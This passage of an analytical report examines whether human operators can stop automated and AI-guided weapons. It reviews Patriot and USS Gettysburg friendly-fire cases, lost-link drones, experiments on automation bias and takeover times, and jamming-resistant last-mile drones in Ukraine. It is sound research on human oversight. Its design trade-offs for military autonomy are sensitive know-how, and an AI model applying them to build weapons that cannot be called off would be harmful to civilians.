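That panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), noted how rarely Patriot faced a real enemy. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot also mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice. That is one mistake per 20,500 sorties, but 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements.

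Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew told that the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time would not know that nearly a third of its alarms are false.

The ratio of false targets to real ones may be worse in a city. If a munition searches a district containing one rocket launcher and 5,000 vans, and its software mistakes one van in 1,000 for a launcher, it will identify about five vans as launchers and find at most one real launcher. An operator who approves every target it identifies will usually be approving an attack on a van.

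The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because no ballistic missile it engaged caused damage or deaths. The board accepted that crews would need a largely automatic system against a heavy missile attack, but found such a system poorly suited to conditions over Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

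In the short run, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile would often have arrived before permission to shoot at it, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. A stop that depends on a distant headquarters can prevent mistaken launches by blocking nearly all launches, including necessary ones. Patriot fired no more missiles after the restriction, and luckily there were no more incoming missiles to intercept.

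The Army later tested new software and a new control centre meant to help crews see what was happening, but Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents were still too frequent in the test. The crews' training had again been inadequate. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the software's classifications, though it had not made their training much longer. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew is supposed to be able to stop it.

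### USS Gettysburg: five minutes without an order

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The US Navy published its investigation a year later. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had just attacked with drones and cruise missiles, and the sailors on duty mistook the jets for more incoming weapons. The ship's commanding officer decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement. But like the Patriot crews, the sailors in the control room relied on equipment to identify friendly aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that these sailors did not know their IFF system was faulty.

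Other people saw the mistake almost at once. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone radioed "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired again within about a minute of the first launch, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

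A prompt order to cease fire would not have saved the first aircraft, but it might have prevented the second launch. Some people did call for a cease-fire, but the ship's crew ignored them or did not hear them. The people who noticed the mistake could not stop the firing because they did not control the weapons and their warnings did not lead to an order in the control room.

Investigators put most of the blame on the commanding officer. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. They also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that others aboard did not challenge the decision hard enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of its group. But replacing the captain would not have fixed the fault in the identification software, which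 the Navy found also affected other types of ship. The Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting the wider combat system.

Pilots have transponders and radios that can alert an operator to a mistaken attack. People in a plumber's van have neither, so an operator watching a munition dive on them will get no such warning.

(An American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, after what the military called "incorrect targeting", according to Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, but investigators have yet to explain it.)

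### Lohatla: a gun too quick to stop

On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a live-fire exercise at the Lohatla training centre. They were firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that the repaired gun then swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 shells along the row in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). The shells killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

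Accounts of the burst differ. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that the minister put its length at one-eighth of a second. That is hard to believe, because a single barrel would have had to fire at least 120 shells a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. An early press report in the Mail & Guardian described an officer trying in vain to stop the gun as it fired hundreds of shells. If the minister's figures are even roughly right, nobody had time to reach the gun, because the burst lasted about as long as an alert operator needs to press a button.

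The board of inquiry ruled out both software and negligence as causes, although early reports had focused on the gun's computer. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a part linking the hand-drive selector to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same failure had already occurred in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

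A successful exercise was poor evidence that the guns were safe. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. Yet with ten faulty guns among 48, eight chosen at random would include at least one faulty gun about 87 per cent of the time.

Mechanical end-stops might have worked at Lohatla. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, believed that the gun lacked them. They would have kept it from turning outside its permitted arc and cut its power, and Young took their absence as a sign of negligence. An opposition politician quoted in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* likewise asked about the fixed pins that should have limited where the gun could fire. Neither had investigated the gun, but the principle is sound. End-stops could keep an automated gun at a checkpoint from pointing at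 the flats across the road, without any action by its crew.

### Two drones that stopped listening

In the two remaining cases, the operators lost control but had much more time to respond. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an apparently unarmed helicopter drone weighing more than a tonne, in Maryland. About 75 minutes after takeoff, its operators lost their link to it. The drone was programmed to return to base if this happened, but FlightGlobal reports that it flew north-west instead because of what the Navy called a "software anomaly".

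A Navy Fire Scout drone that had lost contact with its operators flew 23 miles in roughly half an hour and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, it was about 40 miles from the capital when the Navy alerted the aviation authorities. At that speed, it would have reached the city in about 50 more minutes. The operators restored contact by switching to a different ground control station and guided the drone home. The Navy then grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

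The link and the rule for handling its loss had failed together. The earlier table of lost-link rules applies only if a weapon follows the rule its designers chose, but that rule is software and can fail. The second control station was the useful safeguard because it gave the operators another way to send a command, and they had half an hour to try it. A crew whose munition is ten seconds from a van could not change stations in time.

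On 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper, a large American drone, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It kept flying towards Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, drawing on leaked Pentagon documents, reports that repeated attempts to regain control failed. The Air Force then sent an F-15E fighter, which fired a missile at the drone before it reached the border. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* records that the drone hit a mountainside in a remote area, with no reports of civilian injuries.

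The F-15E was a stop that shared nothing with the drone. It did not depend on the Reaper's radio, battery or software, so whatever had gone wrong on board could not disable it. Few other stops are so independent, but this one needed a fighter within reach, a drone slow enough to catch and an empty place for it to fall. A small munition over a city offers none of these. The missile might do more damage than the munition, and the pieces of both would land in the streets. (A later section deals with who takes charge of the wreckage.)

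### Where the stop sequence broke

The table shows which of the five steps of a stop, from noticing the problem to leaving the weapon harmless, failed in each case.

| Case | Kind of failure | Time available | Step that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrongful engagement | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Noticing: every sign pointed to a missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Wrongful engagement | The missile's flight | Noticing: the crew believed in a false track |
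| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Wrongful engagement | About a minute between launches | Deciding and sending: warnings produced no effective order |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Misfire | Two seconds at most | Noticing: the burst ended before anyone could react |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Loss of control | At least half an hour | Sending: restored through a second station |
| Reaper, 2009 | Loss of control | Until the border | Sending: replaced by a fighter's missile |

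The two successful interventions came in the cases with the most time, and neither drone was attacking anyone. Where a weapon was already firing at people, nobody stopped it before it killed or nearly killed them. Better communications might have helped in two cases, by giving the Patriot crew a fuller picture of the airspace around the Tornado and by getting the cease-fire calls through to the Gettysburg's control room. More training could have helped the Patriot crews, but not the soldiers standing beside the gun at Lohatla.

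Six cases are too few to show how common each kind of breakdown is. Unlike the weapon in the van case, none of these weapons was attacking a target in a city. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews were defending themselves or others against what they took for incoming missiles, so people could have died if they had held fire. A crew hunting a parked rocket launcher can often take the time to break off and look again, which should make stopping easier to justify.

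### Successes that leave no wreckage

Accident inquiries cannot show how reliably operators stop mistaken attacks, because armed forces investigate when something has gone badly wrong. If an operator doubts a symbol and holds fire, the aircraft lands without its crew ever knowing, and there may be nothing to investigate. In 2003, Patriot crews mistakenly fired on aircraft in two investigated shootings. They would have stopped half of all mistaken attacks if they correctly rejected two other false alarms, and 99 per cent if they rejected 198, but the two shootings would look the same to investigators in either case.

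There are hints that operators have sometimes stopped a weapon in time. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 war, and the Gettysburg targeted a third jet without firing at it. To calculate how often this happens, a force would have to log every alarm and cancelled attack, including those that ended well, and then check what each target was.

The old cases are also a limited guide to software that learns from examples. The British board could examine the criteria in Patriot's computer and conclude that they were too broad, but an image-recognition program trained on thousands of pictures has no such list of criteria. If it mistook the van for a launcher, investigators could rerun it on the recorded picture with the pipes painted out and see whether the answer changed. That might identify the cause of one mistake, but they would still not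 know which other vehicles the program would get wrong, or whether a retrained version would make new mistakes.

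## What experiments and surveys show about human supervisors

Experimenters can count errors that accident investigators cannot, because they know the right decision in every trial, including those that end well. A supervisor with a stop button can make two kinds of error. One is a missed stop, which lets a wrong attack go ahead, such as the dive on the plumber's van, and the other is a needless stop, which calls off an attack on a real rocket launcher. Counting only one kind reveals little about how good a supervisor is, because a crew that aborts every attack never misses a stop but also never hits a launcher.

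Automation bias, which Hawley blamed for the Patriot shootings, mostly leads supervisors to fail to stop strikes they should stop. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator makes the first kind of error by approving a strike on the van because the screen labels it a launcher, and the second by letting the munition dive on the van because no alarm has sounded. A human on the loop is mainly exposed to errors of omission, yet the recent military experiments deal almost entirely with errors of commission.

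Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The experimenters told everyone that the ordinary instruments were completely reliable and warned the aided group that the computer was not. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares responses to the same events with and without an aid, and traces omission errors to the aid rather than to general carelessness. People with the aid did modestly better on all the other events. An aid can therefore improve a crew's average performance while making it more likely to miss the rare event that the aid also misses.

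### Redirecting missiles in flight

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect after launch. The Navy expected to fire up to 128 in one strike and wanted some to circle until a target appeared, much as a loitering munition does. Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how well people would supervise these missiles in flight.

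Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, gave 64 students a paper mock-up of a missile control screen. After about 90 minutes of training, each student chose which missile to send to a new target. In one trial, the students saw only which missiles could reach the target and how long they had to decide. In the other, they also saw the computer's ranking of the missiles. This ranking was wrong for half of the students, because they had intelligence that the computer lacked.

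The ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate. When the ranking was wrong, they made more mistakes but took no longer to decide, which suggests that many did not weigh the conflicting intelligence. Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from their next design and kept the list of available missiles. Each student made only one decision with the ranking, so the experiment could not show whether people learn to distrust bad advice.

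In a later simulation testing how many missiles one person could handle, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. With 16, they did worse on three measures and lost track of the situation. Performance fell sharply once they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. A similar experiment with 42 students did not reproduce the effect of the number of missiles, so the evidence for the limit of twelve that researchers often take from this work is weaker than it appears.

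*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine studies of people controlling several vehicles or aircraft. One person could handle one or two drones when much of the flying or target-finding needed attention, and four or five when the drones mostly navigated by themselves and proposed actions for approval. One person could handle eight to twelve when the vehicles also did all their own navigation. Most of the researchers relied on expert observers to judge whether the operators' performance was acceptable.

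These figures describe keeping a mission going, which is easier than catching a mistaken dive. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) accounted for the time drones wait while the operator deals with another drone, works out what is going on, or has not realised that anything needs attention. This reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, which would turn twelve into four. The number fell by 36 per cent even when the drones acted alone unless the operator objected.

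A munition that is already diving can't wait for the operator's attention as a circling drone can. Suppose each munition dives once, at a random moment within an hour, and the operator needs 17 seconds to notice a mistake and decide, as in the earlier example. About 3 per cent of dives would need the operator's attention at the same time as another if there were four munitions, and about 10 per cent if there were twelve. If an army times the munitions to strike together, most of the dives will overlap.

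### Approving an attack or vetoing it

A weapon can be designed to wait for the operator's approval before it attacks, or to attack unless the operator vetoes it in time, as Patriot did in automatic mode. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted, because a launcher can escape while the weapon waits for approval, whereas a weapon that attacks unless vetoed can hit a van by mistake.

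Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Ruff and colleagues, using up to four drones, compared requiring an operator's approval for actions with letting the system act unless the operator vetoed it. Operators who had to approve actions performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more. But every approval takes time, and performance can drop steeply when operators have many to give. In other experiments on scheduling drones' tasks, operators did better with a veto. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept the veto for emergencies such as shutting down a reactor, but consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is much less certain.

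Approval does not guarantee that anyone checks. In an experiment by Dunlap, operators supervised up to eight armed drones whose proposals were usually right. They became used to accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they killed more things that were not targets. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation in Geneva making the same point: an operator who presses the approve button by reflex exercises little judgement, if any. (The delegation was arguing that human control is a poor standard, but its remark is equally awkward for anyone who relies on a stop button.)

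### How long it takes to come back

The best measurements of how quickly an inattentive supervisor can step in come from research on self-driving cars. In these cars the software drives until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

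Across 520 cases in an earlier review, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from automated driving, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four manufacturers' real cars gave a much lower average, 1.14 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a system designed around the average would fail many of them. In a study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took about 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. Supervisors watching a crowded city street through a munition's camera may be slowed in a similar way.

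AeroVironment's patent allows its operator 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which many of these drivers would have exceeded. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond and needed about 6 more to take over well. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies and, according to a summary by the Greek road safety observatory NRSO, found that quicker takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping. An operator who presses the stop button immediately may likewise abort good attacks along with bad ones.

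In almost all this research, the driver is alerted when something is wrong, so the driving figures, like the FAA's measurements, leave out the time an operator would spend noticing a mistake. That time could be most of the delay.

### Who follows bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn report the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

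Participants who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to become readier to follow a machine as they gain a little familiarity with AI, then more careful as they gain more. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

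*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that some soldiers do this task differently from civilians, though Horowitz and Kahn had earlier seen no reason to expect this. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, they estimated the chances of such a switch at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

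The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. Military education may explain the gap, but the two groups also took part at different times. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part three years later. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course.

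Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure probably exaggerates distrust, because the number of rounds it covers matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well in the experiment, and half of the advice was correct, they would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 12 per cent of rounds.

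Human distrust of an automated system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference than the aircraft studies did. In its first experiment, 135 participants simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with every image marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A talking humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

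When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before hearing from the robot and 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. These figures imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they still had some sense of when they were wrong. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that the people were civilians than a judgement that the people were enemies.

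In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wing and tail with a guide. In the drone task they had only a fading memory to go on, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident from the start. An operator with a sharp, steady picture of the van is closer to the aircraft task, but one with a shaky picture of a grey shape between buildings is closer to Holbrook and colleagues' participants and may accept the software's label.

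High stakes may instead make people distrust algorithms. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that found strong aversion to algorithms, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. If crews behave like this over a city, they will stop more strikes needlessly but may miss fewer that should be stopped. That trade-off would be reasonable when an abort only means making another pass, but poor when the launcher is about to fire.

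### A thousand attacks, ten mistakes

In an earlier example, software found five vans for every launcher. Suppose better software, or a check before the dive, cuts wrong targets to 1 per cent of attacks. A separate alarm warns the crew when an attack looks mistaken. It sounds for 90 per cent of wrong targets and 5 per cent of right ones. Over 1,000 attacks, the results would be roughly as follows.

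| Target | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (10 attacks) | 9 | 1 |
| Right (990 attacks) | 50 | 940 |

The alarm sounds 59 times, and 50 of those warnings, or about 85 per cent, are false. It is a good alarm by most standards, and most of its warnings are false only because correct targets outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

A crew that supervises ten attacks a day would hear an alarm about every other day, but a real one only about every eleven days, after five or six false ones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that people often disregard unreliable systems. If this crew comes to ignore two alarms in three, it will stop three of the ten wrong attacks instead of nine. It may also miss the wrong attack that did not set off the alarm, because it has come to rely on the alarm instead of checking for itself.

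Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive. If it sounded for 1 per cent of right targets and 60 per cent of wrong ones, false alarms would drop from 50 to 10, but most alarms would still be false. The alarm would also miss four wrong attacks instead of one.

The harm done by false alarms depends on what the crew loses by obeying them. If the crew can order a wave-off and look again, obeying every alarm delays 5 per cent of good attacks and catches nine mistakes out of ten. If stopping destroys the munition, the crew wastes 50 munitions on false alarms to prevent nine wrongful attacks, and its commander will soon tell it to be less cautious. A reversible stop that wastes little therefore also helps keep people attentive to alarms.

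According to Kahn and colleagues, a review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has watched a weapon make 99 correct attacks in a row has little reason to suspect that the next one will be wrong.

### What design changes gained and cost

The evidence is clearest for alerts. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster when they heard or felt an alert than when they got a visual alert or none. Drivers who had already done one takeover in the experiment also responded faster, which supports practising stops. Timing the alert is harder. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts's warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

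Another simulation used fewer, better-aimed alerts. A computer tracked where operators were looking and how much time remained, and warned them only when it predicted that they would fail to protect a drone. The drones took half as much damage as they did without warnings. Such a system must track the operator's eyes and model the danger correctly, and it would give no warning about a mistaken target that it classified as normal.

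Explanations have had more mixed results. In the study that Schneier on Security reproduces, explaining the AI's recommendations reduced aversion and made people evaluate them more thoughtfully. Lower aversion helps prevent needless stops, but it could also make operators miss more of the necessary ones. For example, the explanation "long tubes on the roof of a vehicle" accurately describes the van but makes the wrong label more convincing. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the best designs get people to check the machine's output independently. For a weapon over a city, this could mean showing the operator the van's roof from a second angle before revealing the software's label.

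Taking advice off the screen protects people from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice. Cummings and Guerlain accepted slower decisions when they dropped their ranking. They cite Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots in icy conditions, in which correct advice helped and wrong advice left pilots worse off than those who had none. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show people the current situation without telling them what to do.

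The evidence for a forced pause is weaker. Holbrook and colleagues set no time limit and made participants commit to an answer before they heard the robot's. Most participants still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Extra time did not help much because they had nothing new to look at. A pause before a dive would probably help more if the operator could use it to zoom in or send another aircraft past.

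Assigning fewer weapons to each operator leaves more time for each weapon but requires more operators. An army with 200 munitions in the air would need 17 operators if each supervised twelve, and 50 if each supervised four. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a simulation of armed drones in which the best number was two to four per operator, and performance was much worse beyond five. An army short of trained people will be tempted to plan for more weapons per operator.

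Training helps, but it can't be relied on to make up for a bad interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

### What officers and the public have said

Surveys can show whether people want a human to be able to intervene, though the larger ones have mostly covered other topics. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers judged hypothetical AI systems for high-level decisions. Lushenko varied the systems' features and found that trust depended on their technical features, how commanders would use them, and how they were overseen.

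*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes a related experiment in which American service members were doubtful about teaming up with machines in an imagined war against a major power. Their trust depended partly on regulatory oversight, one of nine features of the technology that Lushenko varied, along with its use and results, according to the Modern War Institute's version of the article. Oversight can mean regulatory approval of a munition, so the finding does not necessarily show that service members want an emergency stop.

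Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that officers may approve AI weapons they do not trust. A commander under pressure to find a launcher might therefore send a munition over a city despite serious doubts about its software, counting on the stop button if the software fails.

The public's views are even harder to connect with overrides. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn asked their 9,000 participants whether they agreed with seven statements about AI, none of which mentioned weapons or a person's ability to intervene. About 43 per cent agreed with "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous", and 46 per cent agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Agreement that AI is more accurate exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points among the younger, university-educated participants, but disagreement led by 7 points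 among the West Point cadets.

A more useful survey would make people choose between competing goals. Researchers could ask officers whether they would keep a radio link for stopping a munition if the link might reveal the crew's position, or if keeping it meant that jamming would cause one attack in ten to fail. Governments disagree about this trade-off, and asking people about trust in general cannot settle the disagreement.

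### From the laboratory to a street

The experiments differ most from combat in how often the machine is wrong. Researchers who assign advice at random make about half of it wrong, because they need enough mistakes to measure. At the 1 per cent error rate in the earlier example, they would have to watch 10,000 attacks to see 100 wrong targets. A crew that supervises ten attacks a day would need almost three years to reach that number. The cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes. Such a test does not measure how the same people would do in the sixth hour of a night shift, after weeks without noticing a mistake by the software.

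The tasks also had right answers, since an aircraft was either friendly or hostile and an image had shown either enemies or civilians. But when a bus pulls up beside a real launcher, two careful officers might disagree about whether to stop the attack, so an experimenter can time the decision but cannot always mark it right or wrong.

None of these participants was under fire, and none could kill anyone by pressing a button too late. Fear might make a crew more alert or quicker to strike, but simulators and questionnaires can't show which. An army could come closer to real conditions by flying unarmed munitions over a training village, with full-length shifts and a few staged mistakes that the crews did not expect. If it recorded both missed and needless stops, it would at least learn whether its own operators can use the stop button.

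## How overrides fare in current wars

The people in these experiments always had a working button. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links, so a pilot who notices a mistake may have no way to correct it. Drones are the main weapon there. Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov claims they account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), a figure from one side in the war.

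People still fly most of these drones. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots steered them to the target area by hand, and that image-recognition software handled the last stretch because of jamming.

### Proposing a target and finishing an attack

Much of the alarm about AI in other wars concerns software that suggests targets to people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons, which it says are now in use in Ukraine. For Iran and Gaza, it refers to harm linked to military AI more broadly, citing a Bloomberg report on the American military's use of AI to speed up operations against Iran and an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

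When software identifies targets, the best chance to prevent a wrongful attack comes before launch, when an officer can reject the target. Once an aircraft has released a guided bomb, its crew can at most change where the bomb lands. They may also have no reason to do so, because if the software has wrongly marked a man as a militant, the building they see is still the one they were told to strike.

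Most of the evidence on overrides comes from the war in Ukraine. Armies have also used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Gulf, but little is public about how crews control them.

How late a person can intervene in an attack depends on the type of drone. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a *New York Times* report (Kramer, 2026), describes several generations of drones in Ukraine. Pilots steer some by radio or fibre-optic cable, and others fly to programmed coordinates. Newer models carry "last mile" software, which completes the attack after a pilot has picked the target, and the newest pick the target themselves.

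| Type | What a person can still stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets | The decision to attack | Launch; after that it depends on the weapon |
| Drone piloted by radio | The attack, by steering away | Just before impact, or earlier if the link fails |
| Drone piloted through a cable | The attack, by steering away | Just before impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Drone with last-mile software | The attack, if the software accepts a cancellation | Just before impact, or earlier if the link fails |
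| Long-range drone with a stored destination and no link | Nothing in flight | Launch |
| Self-targeting drone with no link | Nothing in flight | Launch |

A person chooses the target for a drone with last-mile software, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. But once its link fails, its pilot can do no more to stop it than the crew of a self-targeting drone could.

### The last twenty seconds

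A drone attacking a defended target flies towards the jammers protecting the target. Jamming adds to the signal loss below the rooflines, so the link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight. The attack usually fails then too, unless the drone has guidance software. This software lets the pilot mark the target while the picture is still good, and the drone keeps steering towards it after contact ends.

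The pilot therefore has to choose from further away, on a smaller image. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the plumber's van, it flies the last 20 seconds without the pilot's control. The pilot would have had the best view in those seconds to see that the tubes on the roof were pipes, or that a bus had pulled up alongside.

Armies have a strong reason to accept software that completes an attack after jamming cuts the operator's link, even though nobody can then stop the attack. As an invented example, suppose an army launches 1,000 attacks, ten of them aimed at the wrong target, and jamming cuts the link in seven attacks out of ten. Without the software, those 700 attacks fail. If the software always works, the army gains 693 hits on real targets, but seven attacks on wrong targets also go through. The army gets nearly all of the benefit, while the people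 attacked by mistake suffer the harm.

The software also has one advantage for civilians. A drone that loses contact with its pilot over a city will come down, often with a live warhead, and if the software guides it to a real target, it does not fall on a random roof.

Most claims about how well this works come from the people who make or fly the drones. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report, describes the Bumblebee, a Ukrainian-operated drone that can continue its attack after losing all contact with its operator. Developers and soldiers said that such drones had flown thousands of combat sorties by January 2026. Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that they were using it. The software can pick out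 a particular target from a stored library. The drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, so the same aircraft could be semi-autonomous on one flight and autonomous on the next.

In August, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment similarly said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts the link. None of these accounts reports how many flights lost the link or what the drones hit afterwards. A sortie count shows that the technology is in regular use, but not what mistakes occurred.

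*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. A pilot who marks a target and then loses the link has arguably verified it. On that reading, a person must choose the target but need not be able to call off the attack afterwards. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell how far the prohibition reaches.

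### Drones with nobody to call

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, a small Russian aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) had reported AI-guided Molniyas in mass use over the city three days before the strike. Ukraine says Russia first tested them there in May, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

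If a drone cannot receive commands, its crew cannot abort the attack after launch. The lack of radio traffic also makes it harder for residents to protect themselves, because detectors that rely on radio signals have nothing to pick up. Zakharchenko reports that the AI-guided Molniyas may escape early warning by conventional drone detectors.

Meduza reports Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. It adds that no deaths from the systems' attacks had been reported by late August.

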